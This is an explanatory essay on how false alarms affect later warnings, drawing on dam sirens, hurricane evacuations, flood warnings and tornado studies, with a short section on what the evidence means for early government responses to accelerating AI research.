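# The cry-wolf effect: what false alarms do to later warnings, and what this means for early government action on AI acceleration

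## What is the cry-wolf effect and how is it measured?

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in people's willingness to act on a warning because earlier warnings proved false. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raised so many false alarms for fun that nobody came when a wolf appeared. Forecasters, emergency managers and hospital engineers have worried about the effect for decades, and this worry affects how readily they sound an alarm. Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is and, for some hazards, whether it exists.

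Carnation, a town of about 2,200 people in Washington State, has had more reason than most to think about the cry-wolf effect. It lies 14 river miles below the South Fork Tolt Dam, which supplies water to Seattle but not to Carnation. For decades, Seattle tested the dam's evacuation sirens every Wednesday at noon. On Tuesday 28 July 2020, the sirens sounded and a recorded voice announced that the dam had failed. Traffic jammed the few roads out, some drivers cut through yards, and others left their cars and ran for higher ground. The dam was undamaged. According to the *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025), which Seattle commissioned, metal shavings from a newly drilled hole had probably shorted out a backup controller. The short also locked operators out of the controls, so the sirens ran for 38 minutes.

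More false alarms followed, up to March 2024, when a contractor's employee in Illinois set off the weekly test two hours early because the software read the time from a computer on Central Time. The first alarm had emptied most of the town, according to *Multiple false alarms warning of a dam failure*, from the Seattle radio station KUOW. During three of the later ones, Mayor Jim Ribail was alone on Evacuation Hill, the high ground where residents are supposed to gather. "People just stopped evacuating the city because it didn't mean anything," he said in the Snoqualmie Valley Record's *A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible* (2025). Seattle switched the sirens off in spring 2024 and on again in November 2025. When crews came to remove the old equipment in March 2026, one resident asked online whether this meant the town had a new system, according to the Snoqualmie Valley Record's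 *Old Tolt Dam Early Warning System taken out of Carnation* (2026).

The empty hill is weaker evidence of a cry-wolf effect than it seems. KUOW counted eight false alarms in four years. The independent review lists more than 15 incidents, but many are weekly tests that failed to sound properly, one is a four-second sounding that a technician set off by accident, and two trace back to a siren at a Girl Scout camp. Only the July 2020 incident on that list brought an evacuation order to the whole town, so the people who stayed home later were mostly not ignoring the same message. The hill is also meant for people on foot. Officials advise anyone with a car to drive out of town, where the mayor would not have seen them. Some residents did start to evacuate in March 2024. Because the dam has never failed, nobody knows how Carnation's residents would respond if it did.

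### Breznitz's hypothesis

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa who studied stress, turned the fable into a research question in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the threat. Each false alarm made them trust the warning system less, according to an account in the magazine Nautilus. Breznitz wrote of a "false alarm effect", and Major and Atwood's *Understanding the influence of the “cry wolf hypothesis” and “false alarm effect”* notes that writers often use that term and "cry-wolf hypothesis" interchangeably.

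Breznitz's volunteers lost belief in the warning, but the cry-wolf effect proper is a fall in *compliance*, which means taking the action a warning calls for, such as sheltering, evacuating or going to the patient. Lost belief can reduce compliance, but it doesn't always. Someone may distrust a siren and still leave when it sounds, because the drive takes only an hour and a flood could kill them. In Carnation, there is plenty of evidence of lost belief, including a resident who told the reviewers that many in the town "have been conditioned to not take this alarm seriously," but the evidence of lost compliance is limited to the mayor's hill.

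### Hits, misses and false alarms

The standard bookkeeping comes from signal detection theory, a framework that David Green and John Swets developed in the 1960s for decisions under uncertainty. Either there is a warning or there isn't, and either the event happens or it doesn't, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a forecaster covers one county for 10,000 days, and tornadoes strike on 30 of them:

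| | Tornado | No tornado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Warning** | 25 hits | 75 false alarms |
| **No warning** | 5 misses | 9,895 correct silences |

Of the forecaster's 100 warnings, 75 were false alarms. The *false alarm ratio* (FAR) is the share of warnings that were false alarms, so here it is 75%, which is about the real figure for tornado warnings in the United States. The *false alarm rate* divides the same 75 by the number of days on which nothing happened, which was 9,970, and comes to about 0.75%. Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of 100. Counting quiet hours instead of quiet days would make the rate far smaller but leave the ratio unchanged.

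Specialists mix the two up. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues had to correct *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), one of the standard papers on the subject, because they had written "rate" where they meant "ratio". Their correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), reported that 10 of 26 articles using the terms in American Meteorological Society journals between 2001 and 2007 did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions. It suggested calling the ratio the "probability of false alarm", but engineers who test threat detectors already use that phrase for the rate.

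A high ratio need not mean a bad detector. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the event happens, *h* the share of events that the detector catches, and *f* the false alarm rate. Then

FAR = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*]

When events are rare, *p* is tiny, and even a very small *f* far exceeds *hp*. For example, a recent safety assessment put the Tolt Dam's chance of failing at 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a siren system far better than Carnation's caught every failure and sounded by mistake in only one year out of a hundred. Over 10,000 years it would give one true alarm and about 100 false ones, for a FAR of 99%. To bring the FAR down to 50%, the sirens could sound by mistake only once in 10,000 years. The reviewers thought it nearly impossible to prevent new false alarms from the actual system unless Seattle greatly simplified it.

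The FAR also depends partly on where designers set a detector's threshold, the strength of evidence at which it gives the alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Designers usually set it low, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automated alerts, because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR gives fog at airports as a case where deliberate over-forecasting may be justified. But if Breznitz was right, each false alarm may also weaken the next warning, which this reasoning leaves out.

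### Near misses

Barnes and colleagues objected in 2007 that forecasters get no credit for close calls in the two-by-two table, and they proposed a continuum instead. It runs from the plain false alarm, where nothing follows the warning, to the hit, where the event arrives at the place and time named. In between are events that were a little too far away, too late or too weak to count as hits.

Where a warning falls on this continuum depends on who is judging it. If a tornado crosses the far corner of a county, the forecaster counts the warning as a hit, but a family 15 miles away has spent an hour in the basement in calm weather. Their *perceived FAR*, the share of warnings they believe were false, rises even though the official FAR falls. The term "near miss" also has more than one meaning. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London (Mackie, 2023), defines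 it as an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but didn't. For studying responses to warnings, the more useful meaning is an event that happened but spared the person or place warned. Mackie also notes that people differ widely in what they count as a false alarm.

The cause of a false alarm may matter as much as its place on the continuum. In February 2017, nearly 180,000 people left their homes below Oroville Dam in California after erosion threatened an emergency spillway. Operators got the situation under control and the flood never came, so by a strict count the warning was a false alarm. The Tolt reviewers class it as a near miss, and judge from research on similar events that such warnings do not erode credibility, presumably because everyone could see the damaged spillway. They contrast it with sirens that malfunction when no danger exists. They cite a study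 which found that a single malfunction in Ventura, California, in 2000 did not make people less willing to respond, but add that siren systems elsewhere have lost credibility because of repeated malfunctions. Some cases fall between the two, such as the tsunami sirens that Washington officials set off prematurely after a real earthquake near Alaska, which Chitnis (2026) described in *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake*.

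### Why people ignore warnings

People may stay put for very different reasons when a siren sounds, and counting how many evacuated doesn't reveal those reasons.

One response to false alarms is sensible discounting. If three warnings in four are false, the next one means roughly a 25% chance of harm, and it is reasonable to treat it that way. Whether to act then depends on the cost-loss threshold, the probability of harm above which acting costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) found that about 90% of experimental subjects matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they responded about half the time to an alarm that was right half the time. These subjects followed the evidence, though not quite optimally, because if a 50% alarm is worth answering once, it is worth answering every time.

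Another is distrust of the source. People lose trust in whoever runs the alarm, and then doubt other things the same organisation tells them. Collienne Becker, who was at home in Carnation in July 2020, was still afraid after going on a tour that officials had arranged to show residents that the dam was safe. "I just don't trust Seattle Public Utilities," she said in High Country News' *Tolt River Dam false alarms prompt worry and distrust*. The reviewers suspected that the sirens had also damaged confidence in the dam, although it had not malfunctioned.

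Alert fatigue is a fall in response caused by the number of alerts, whether true or false. Carnation's Wednesday tests were announced as tests, so they weren't false alarms, but the town heard about 1,700 of them between 1986 and 2020. "After a while, you just don't pay attention," another resident told High Country News. The federal dam regulator blamed both the frequent tests and the false alarms when it wrote that the sirens had "clearly become detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety". Because both came from the same loudspeakers, it is hard to see how anyone could have worked out how much each contributed.

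A cure for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A more accurate detector, or a warning that includes the probability that it is correct, addresses the concerns of people who sensibly discount warnings. It does little for people who think the operator is incompetent. For them, an honest account of what went wrong might help, and Breznitz devoted a chapter to whether explaining the causes of false alarms restores credibility. On its *Tolt Dam Early Warning System* page, Seattle Public Utilities now promises one audible test a year, which should reduce fatigue but gives Becker no new reason to trust the utility.

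### Ways of measuring the effect

Ideally, a researcher would take two identical towns, issue a string of false alarms in one, and then send both the same true warning. Nobody can do this with real floods, so each method researchers use lacks some part of this design.

| Method | What it captures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated intentions | What people expect to do at the next warning | Expectations may not survive a real siren |
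| Recalled behaviour | What people say they did last time | Memory is selective, and the outcome colours it |
| Casualty statistics | Deaths and injuries where false alarms were common or rare | Many other things also determine who gets hurt |
| Phone location data | Who moved, when and how far | Movement does not reveal motive |
| Experiments | Choices after randomly assigned false alarms | Low stakes and compressed time |

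Becker told Nautilus that at the next siren she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. Her stated intention may well be accurate, but people also respond to what those around them do, which survey respondents cannot know in advance. In July 2020, staff at Carnation's senior centre realised they had to leave when they saw city workers getting into their cars. Recalled behaviour at least concerns something that happened, but it can confuse cause and effect, because a man who stayed home and came to no harm has a motive to remember the warning as false.

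Casualty statistics measure the outcome people ultimately care about, and Simmons and Sutter used them in 2009 to link high regional rates of false tornado warnings to more deaths and injuries. But that link doesn't establish a cry-wolf effect. Regions with many false alarms may also differ in housing, in how often storms strike at night, or in the storms themselves, and the figures do not show whether anybody disregarded a warning. Phone location data would have settled the question about the mayor's hill by showing whether his constituents were at home or on the road out of town. Such data are much less useful for tornadoes, because the right response is to go downstairs, which barely changes a phone's location.

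Only experiments establish cause directly, because the researcher decides at random who gets the false alarms. In a 2023 experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, people spent points on protection over ten imaginary seasons, and those whose forecasts were prone to false alarms bought less protection than those with more accurate forecasts. However, participants risked losing points rather than their homes, and playing all ten seasons in one sitting left them little time to forget false alarms. These differences in method probably explain some of the disagreement in the field. Breznitz found the effect in the laboratory, but much of the research on households facing hurricanes, tornadoes and floods has not.

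### AI acceleration as a warning problem

Governments may soon face a version of this problem with *AI acceleration*, meaning AI systems doing so much of AI research that progress in AI itself speeds up. One way to prepare is an *escalation ladder*, a planned series of increasingly severe government responses, called *rungs*. A low rung might require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and a high one might halt a training run. An early rung is useful only if the government takes it before the evidence is conclusive, and a government that acts on modest probabilities will often be responding to dangers that turn out not to exist. Even a rung that works may look like a false alarm afterwards, because the danger it averted never appeared. There may also be no visible damage, like Oroville's broken spillway, to show that the danger was real. The concern is the *credibility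 cost*, the harm expected later because a false alarm left people less willing to heed or support the next warning.

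## Do people stop evacuating after a hurricane or flood that missed?

One of the closest things to a natural test of the cry-wolf effect came in the summer of 1996, when two hurricanes threatened South Carolina eight weeks apart. The governor ordered people off the coast for Hurricane Bertha in July and again for Hurricane Fran in September. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina, and South Carolina got mostly wind damage. More South Carolinians left for Fran than for Bertha, the opposite of what we would expect if false alarms made people ignore warnings.

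### Bertha and Fran

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, geographers at the University of South Carolina, began interviewing less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. They and their assistants stopped people at the entrances of grocery and discount stores, and spoke to 128 residents of Hilton Head, in the south of the state, and 143 of Myrtle Beach, in the north. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reported that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. About three-quarters had either left both times or stayed both times.

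People who stayed mostly said that a direct hit seemed unlikely, that the storm didn't look severe enough, or that their home was safe. Those who left cited the governor's order and media reports about equally often as their main reason, and many also mentioned children, pets, work or holiday plans. For the next hurricane, 48% said their decision would depend on things like the storm's strength and path, about a third said they would leave, and 21% said they would stay. Only a few of those who planned to stay mentioned the storms that had missed, though one complained that "Government leaders cried wolf too often". Of those who planned to stay, 81% had not left for either storm, so a wasted trip in 1996 could not have been their reason. Dow and Cutter concluded that crying wolf had played only a minor role.

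The survey results on trust were less reassuring. Only 6–8% of respondents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, against 15–18% for the Weather Channel. Dow described this as a significant loss of credibility for officials. That would mean the false alarms reduced trust in officials without making people less likely to evacuate. But nobody had surveyed these people before Bertha, so their trust in officials may already have been low before the false alarms.

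The rise in evacuation from 42% to 60% is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than it seems, because Fran was the more dangerous storm. Bertha's winds were around 80 mph for most of its approach, while Fran's came close to 125 mph at one point. If, for example, Fran's extra strength alone would have raised the evacuation rate by 28 points, a cry-wolf effect that lowered it by 10 points would still have left the 18-point rise that Dow and Cutter found.

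A separate survey of the same two storms helps with this problem. For *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (1997), the Florida hurricane researcher Earl "Jay" Baker had 815 residents of the two states interviewed by telephone in January 1997. He found lower evacuation rates than Dow and Cutter did, but the same pattern. In the Myrtle Beach area, 34% left for Bertha and 49% left for Fran. Of those who left for Bertha, 89% left again for Fran. Therefore, only about 4% of the South Carolina sample left for Bertha but stayed for Fran, while about 19% did the opposite.

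Baker also gives figures for North Carolina, where Bertha did strike. Evacuation there rose 13 points, from 44% to 57%, compared with 15 points in South Carolina. If Bertha's miss had discouraged South Carolinians from evacuating, their rate should have risen less than North Carolina's. The comparison is rough, because the two states gave their evacuation orders differently and people were recalling decisions from months earlier, but it is still better evidence against a large cry-wolf effect than the rise in South Carolina alone.

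Baker's respondents also paid more attention to officials than Dow and Cutter's did. Almost half of the South Carolinians who evacuated because of Fran cited advice or orders from elected officials as a reason. Among people who understood that they had to leave, 70% went, compared with 31% of those who had heard no official notice. Both surveys may be right, since people can rate the Weather Channel as more reliable than the governor and still leave when the governor tells them to.

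Two false alarms in one season are not many, so Dow and Cutter went back to some of the people they had interviewed in Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach. Dow and Cutter (2000), in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, followed 123 of them through six storms, all of which spared the county a direct hit:

| Storm | Maximum wind (mph) | Share who left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bertha, July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
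| Fran, September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie, August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis, August–September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
| Floyd, September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene, October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

The share of people who left mostly follows the wind speed and doesn't decline steadily with each miss. Irene is the exception, since fewer people left for it than for the slightly weaker Dennis. It came a month after Floyd, whose evacuation caused traffic jams in which driving 100 miles could take more than 15 hours. That may have put some people off evacuating again, but the sample is too small to tell. It also probably overrepresents people who take hurricanes seriously, because they had agreed to and completed a follow-up survey. In a random telephone survey, only 62% of Horry County residents said they had left for Floyd.

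In the follow-up, however, four of the fifteen people who gave a main reason for staying during Floyd named past experience. *Social Factors as Modifiers of Hurricane Irene Evacuation Behavior in Beaufort County* notes that earlier studies have consistently found people less likely to evacuate if they have lived through hurricanes without major harm. This isn't quite a cry-wolf effect, because someone who stays home safely through a hurricane may learn that the house can withstand one even when the warning was correct.

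### Irene and Sandy

New York seemed to be a counterexample. In August 2011, Mayor Michael Bloomberg ordered everyone out of Zone A, the area most exposed to storm surge, before another Hurricane Irene, which did much less damage than he had feared. In October 2012, he gave the same order for Hurricane Sandy, which killed 43 New Yorkers.

The Dresch family of Staten Island left for Hurricane Irene, and burglars broke into their empty house. They stayed for Sandy. The storm knocked the house off its foundation, and George Dresch, 55, and Angela Dresch, 13, died. The New York World told their story soon afterwards in an article that MintPress News republished. The article also reported that about 9,600 people used the city's shelters during Irene but only 6,100 during Sandy, which seemed to show the same pattern on a larger scale.

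Neither piece of evidence is strong. The burglary gave the family a reason to stay home unrelated to whether they believed the forecast. Zone A had 375,000 residents, and most evacuees don't go to shelters. In Baker's South Carolina sample, only 3% of the people who left for Bertha went to a public shelter, while 59% went to friends or relatives.

Surveys appear to contradict the press account. In New York City, 31% of Zone A residents told the health department that they had evacuated for Irene, and 37% said they had for Sandy. If Irene had made people more likely to ignore the mayor, the share who evacuated should have fallen.

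But the 37% includes people who left after the water arrived. Only 53% of Sandy's evacuees left before the storm reached the city, so about 20% of residents evacuated when the mayor asked them to. The department had no matching figure for Irene. Since Irene flooded far fewer homes, most of its evacuees probably left in advance. If so, compliance may have fallen from somewhere below 31% to about 20%, which could reflect a real cry-wolf effect. But the survey included few Zone A residents, so these estimates are uncertain. Phone location records from both storms could in principle settle the question.

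Other surveys confirm that few people left early. *Evacuation During Hurricane Sandy* (Brown, Parton and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 420 residents of the worst-hit neighbourhoods about six weeks after the storm. Of these, 49% had evacuated at some point, but only 24% before Sandy arrived. The interviewers didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell how many of those who hadn't left before the storm were thinking of Irene.

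The most direct evidence on Irene comes from a health registry of people exposed to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Brown, Gargano and colleagues (2016), in *Hurricane Sandy Evacuation Among World Trade Center Health Registry Enrollees*, studied 1,162 members who lived in Zone A. Roughly 70% of those who had left for Irene also left for Sandy, compared with 40% of those who had stayed, judging from the paper's percentages. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, the odds of leaving were 2.4 times as high for people who had left for Irene. Among those who did leave for Sandy, people who had left for Irene were much more likely to have gone before the storm.

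The registry shows that evacuating for Irene didn't lead most evacuees to stay for Sandy. An unnecessary evacuation may be good practice for a necessary one, but cautious people would leave for both storms even if the first had no effect on them. To learn whether Irene discouraged some evacuees, we would need to know how many of them would have left for Sandy if Irene had been as bad as forecast.

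Irene may also have helped by teaching people that they lived in an evacuation zone. At the time, only half of Zone A residents knew this, and two-thirds of those who stayed did not. In a different survey after Sandy, about 88% knew. Many people who stayed for Irene therefore didn't knowingly ignore the order. If learning about their zone led some of them to evacuate for Sandy, this could have masked a loss of trust among others.

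Baker told the New York World that he had found no sign of a false-alarm effect in his own research. In 1985, residents of Panama City Beach, Florida, evacuated twice for Hurricane Elena, which wandered offshore and then hit Mississippi. Later that year they had to evacuate again for Hurricane Kate, and almost exactly the same percentage left all three times. However, people in Panama City Beach see hurricanes often and can weigh a false alarm against warnings that came true. New Yorkers had only Irene to judge by, and it had brought the city's first evacuation order of its kind.

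City officials also changed their behaviour between Irene and Sandy. Gibbs and Holloway (2013), in *Hurricane Sandy After Action Report and Recommendations*, recount that Bloomberg ordered a general evacuation of hospitals before Irene. Before Sandy, the city told hospitals in Zone A to discharge the patients who could safely go home and keep the rest. Flooding and power cuts then forced five hospitals and about 30 residential facilities to evacuate anyway. Officials had medical reasons, since moving frail patients can kill them, and they were using the best forecasts they had. But the difficulties of the Irene evacuation had been a focus of the city's review of that storm. The false alarm may have made the next evacuation look less attractive to officials as well as residents.

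### Flood warnings in Denver and Japan

Flash floods give people less time and fewer signs beforehand than hurricanes do. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, analysed 419 replies to a postal survey of residents of Denver's floodplains. She found that 78% would prefer more warnings even if this meant more false alarms or close calls, and 77% disagreed that one or two of these would reduce their confidence in future warnings. About a third of those aged 18 to 35 said their confidence would fall, compared with a tenth of those over 75.

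These answers are weak evidence about compliance. Only 16.5% of the people who received the questionnaire returned it, and they were probably more interested in flood warnings than their neighbours were. The question about wanting more warnings began with a reminder that flash floods are difficult to predict, which encourages a generous answer. Barnes cautioned that people may not do what they say they will. Still, the survey suggests that forecasters who hold back warnings for fear of annoying the public may be misjudging how people would react.

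Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, studied evacuation in Kyushu, a flood-prone island in southern Japan, and tried to separate the actual FAR from the perceived one. They calculated the FAR for each municipality, surveyed 997 residents, and found no significant relationship between the actual and perceived FAR. Differences in what residents considered a false alarm didn't explain this result, which held whichever definition they used. Most were fairly lenient and counted a warning as correct if the river reached a dangerous level or broke its banks.

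People who perceived a higher FAR were less likely to evacuate. False alarms may reduce compliance, but only through what people believe about them. Alternatively, people who distrust the forecasters or dislike leaving home may remember more warnings as false. A single survey can't easily distinguish these explanations, though the lack of a link between perceived and actual FAR is some evidence for the second. If these beliefs don't come from actual false alarms, making warnings more accurate may not change them much.

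That would also be a problem for researchers who model flood-warning thresholds. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, for example, models public trust as dependent on the warning system's recent record of success and failure.

Watanabe and her colleagues also asked how people felt when a flood didn't come. On average, they felt less angry and sad than before, and more pleased and at ease. Among people with these positive feelings, the link between a high perceived FAR and staying home was weaker. The Japanese often call a false alarm a *karaburi*, a swing and a miss in baseball. Watanabe and her colleagues suggest that officials could build on the positive feelings by encouraging people to think of it as a *suburi*, a practice swing. They did not test whether the new word would lead more people to evacuate.

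Other evidence from Japan is mixed. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* describes a survey of 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, who had received a heavy rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023. It found no significant difference in protective actions between people who thought earlier warnings had often been false and otherwise similar people who didn't. Surveys about tornado warnings in the United States have also had mixed results on the effect of the perceived false alarm ratio.

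Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found that municipalities with a higher FAR suffered more deaths, injuries and property losses in the 2018 floods in western Japan. But forecasters had published the FAR only by prefecture, so the study's 127 municipalities shared just four values, and other differences between the four prefectures could have produced the result. The values also came from the 2018 floods themselves, so the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings had been about as accurate. Given these limits, the finding is little more than a reason to collect better data.

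### Why evacuation may be a favourable case

The hurricane evidence is fairly reassuring, but hurricanes may be an unusually easy case for the people who issue warnings, because anyone with a television can watch one approach for days. During the storms Dow and Cutter studied, a third of their Horry County respondents left the Weather Channel on all day and another third checked it every hour. Residents who no longer trusted the governor could still look at the weather map and decide to evacuate.

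When a hurricane misses, people can see where it went. Bertha caused at least $135 million in insured losses, so people in Myrtle Beach could tell that the governor hadn't invented the threat. Floyd missed too, and the evacuation went so badly that the governor apologised for it. Yet when Dow and Cutter asked whether evacuating had been appropriate given the uncertainty about the storm's track, 87% of their Horry County group and 84% of coastal residents in general said yes. People seem quite willing to forgive a false alarm when they can see that it was nearly right.

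Finally, much of the decision to evacuate has nothing to do with whether past warnings were accurate. People in these surveys stayed because they had to work, because they thought their house was solid, or because the only road out of Hilton Head was jammed. A false alarm doesn't change these reasons, so even a real loss of trust might affect only a small share of people's decisions, and surveys of this size could easily miss the effect. By Baker's estimate, a sample of 100 can be off by 5 to 8 percentage points, and a 5-point effect in Zone A would have meant nearly 19,000 people.

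A loss of trust could do much more damage when people have only the warning to go on. Residents of Carnation would have to decide whether to believe a dam-failure siren when it sounded, without the three days of television coverage that can precede a hurricane.

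## Do false tornado warnings cost lives?

People have days to prepare for a hurricane but only minutes to respond to a tornado warning, and about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. Tornadoes are therefore a harder test of whether people keep heeding warnings after false alarms than the hurricanes that missed South Carolina, which left residents about as willing to evacuate as before. Four American studies published between 2009 and 2019 looked for a cry-wolf effect in tornado warnings. Three found signs of one, though each in a different outcome, and the most recent found none.

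### Casualties where false alarms are common

The economists Simmons and Sutter looked for the effect in the casualty records of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Where the local FAR was one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. Their follow-up, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (2010), put the standard deviation at 11.7 percentage points, roughly the gap between a FAR of 74% and 86%, and estimated 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries. Tornadoes killed about 59 Americans a year between 1996 and 2006, so if these estimates are right, a nationwide rise of that size in the FAR would mean between 6 and 17 extra deaths a year.

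The estimates come from a regression on a table with one row for each tornado. Each row lists the tornado's deaths and injuries, its strength, the hour and month, how long beforehand forecasters warned of it, and facts about the counties it crossed, such as income, population density and the share of mobile homes. It also lists the share of the state's tornado warnings over the previous 12 months that were false. The regression estimates how much each factor multiplies the expected number of deaths when the others stay the same. Strength matters most by far. Expected deaths from an F5 tornado, the top of the Fujita scale of tornado damage, are about 27,000 times those from an F0. The false alarm estimate is the association between false warnings and deaths that remains after accounting for the other factors.

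Simmons and Sutter also counted false alarms by forecast office area and by television market instead of by state, and over two years instead of one. The association persisted each time, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary definition of "local".

Like other casualty statistics, the regression doesn't show whether anybody ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also be more dangerous in some way that the regression doesn't account for.

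*Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* (Cho and Kurdzo, 2019) notes that the share of warnings that are false alarms varies with the time of day, population density and how often tornadoes occur. It also finds that better radar coverage goes with fewer false alarms and more detected tornadoes. People who live where radar coverage is poor may therefore get both more false alarms and worse warnings of real tornadoes, such as warnings that are vaguer about the location. The regression accounts for how early a warning came, but not for other aspects of its quality.

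The deaths are also concentrated in a few tornadoes. Only 347 of almost 21,000 killed anyone, and 41 of those accounted for half of all deaths. A few disasters can therefore distort the estimates, and in one case they probably did. In the same regression, a warning 6 to 10 minutes ahead was associated with 51% fewer deaths than no warning, but a warning 16 to 20 minutes ahead was associated with 57% more. Sutter and Simmons suspect that this increase is an anomaly caused by a handful of deadly tornadoes that forecasters had warned of well in advance. In Saragosa, Texas, 30 people died in 1987 despite 22 minutes' notice, because the Spanish-language channels that residents watched didn't broadcast the warning. A few such cases could distort the false alarm estimate too. The result for injuries is more reliable, since 1,988 tornadoes injured someone.

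### From errors to distrust

False alarms could cost lives by reducing people's trust in warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examined this in a large regional survey. People who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with the agency's records and found that people's beliefs about accuracy depended partly on how accurate local warnings had been, as well as on their knowledge and demographics.

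This links real errors to perceived errors, perceived errors to trust, and trust to response. But the overall effect can be very small even when each link is moderate. If each of the three links were a correlation of 0.3, which would be respectable for a survey, the correlation between real errors and response would be only about 0.03. Response was also measured by what people said they would do, and people who already distrust the government may be more likely to believe that its warnings are wrong.

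The errors in this chain include missed tornadoes as well as false alarms. If a weather service warns less often to win back trust, it will miss more tornadoes and may lose trust because of those misses instead.

### What people mean by a false alarm

For the National Weather Service, a tornado warning is false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. It doesn't tell the public afterwards which warnings were false. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people to describe a false alarm in their own words, and sorted the answers:

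| What respondents described | Share |
| --- | --- |
| A reasonable warning, but the tornado didn't arrive as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning without good cause | 35.2% |
| Don't know, or no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or a malfunction | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

About four in five respondents understood the basic idea of a false alarm, that someone predicted an event and it didn't happen. Most of them also volunteered an opinion on whether anyone was to blame. One said that weathermen "aren't perfect", while another complained that "they lied to us". The Tolt Dam reviewers drew a similar distinction between Oroville, where the danger was real, and sirens that malfunction. The official FAR treats both kinds of warning alike. Carnation's weekly siren tests would not count towards it, though some of these respondents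 would have called them false alarms.

In this survey, people's definitions of a false alarm did not predict whether they had taken protective action, though one might expect those who think of false alarms as lies or blunders to ignore more warnings.

### Two surveys that disagree

Trainor and colleagues also asked the same people what they had done in an actual warning. Between 2008 and 2010 they picked 17 recent weather events, ranging from violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma to false alarms in Tulsa and Denver, and telephoned households in the affected counties within about a month of each event.

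People in counties with a higher official FAR were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves or their property. The regression coefficient was −0.020 for each percentage point of FAR, so a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of acting (the number of people who act divided by the number who don't) by *e*^(−0.20), or about 0.82. If 60 people in 100 would act in one county, about 55 would act in an otherwise identical county with a FAR ten points higher.

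For taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, the coefficient was −0.049, so the same ten-point increase in FAR lowers the odds by about 39%, a large effect. Households without an emergency plan had 54% lower odds of taking any action, the same reduction in those odds that 38 extra points of FAR would produce.

People's own estimates of how often false alarms happened made no significant difference. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although the official FAR in most of these areas was above 50%. After adjustment for other factors, the official FAR did not predict respondents' estimates.

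Trainor and colleagues describe this as the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the FAR and protective behaviour, but urge significant caution. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. Because the survey used landlines, 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents in these counties. The published fit statistics imply that the main regression included only about 370 of the 804 respondents, presumably because the rest had not answered every question.

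The larger problem is that everyone in a county has the same FAR. The 804 respondents therefore supply at most 17 different values, and the counties, which include the Bronx and rural Oklahoma, differ in many other ways. The FAR also covered the year of the event. When Denver's warning proved false, it raised Denver's ratio and left residents with no tornado to see or hear, so they had less reason to shelter. The regression did not control for whether a tornado had appeared or how strong it was, so some of the link could arise even if nobody remembered an earlier false alarm.

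Four years later, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reported nearly the opposite. It used an online survey from the summer of 2016 of about 4,100 people in twelve south-eastern states, including roughly 1,000 who lived in mobile homes. On average, respondents estimated the FAR at 39%, while the actual figure for their counties averaged 87%. Perceived and actual FAR were uncorrelated. Neither the actual FAR nor the number of warnings in their county predicted whether people had acted on a past tornado alert. People who perceived a higher FAR were more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for every ten percentage points.

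Converted to a ten-point rise in the actual FAR, Lim and colleagues' two estimates are a 6% and a 3% increase in the odds of acting. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals that extend down to falls of about 3% and 6%. So if the measurements are sound, these surveys had enough respondents to rule out a fall as large as the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found.

However, a county's false-alarm rate is a crude measure of what its residents experienced, and a measure this crude tends to hide a real effect. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Many of these 100% rates probably reflect small numbers, because respondents' counties had received only about 12.6 warnings each on average. If each warning has an 87% chance of being false, a county with 12 warnings will have a 100% rate nearly one time in five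 by luck alone. A county with three false warnings and no tornado also gets the same rate as a county with thirty false ones, although their residents have had very different experiences.

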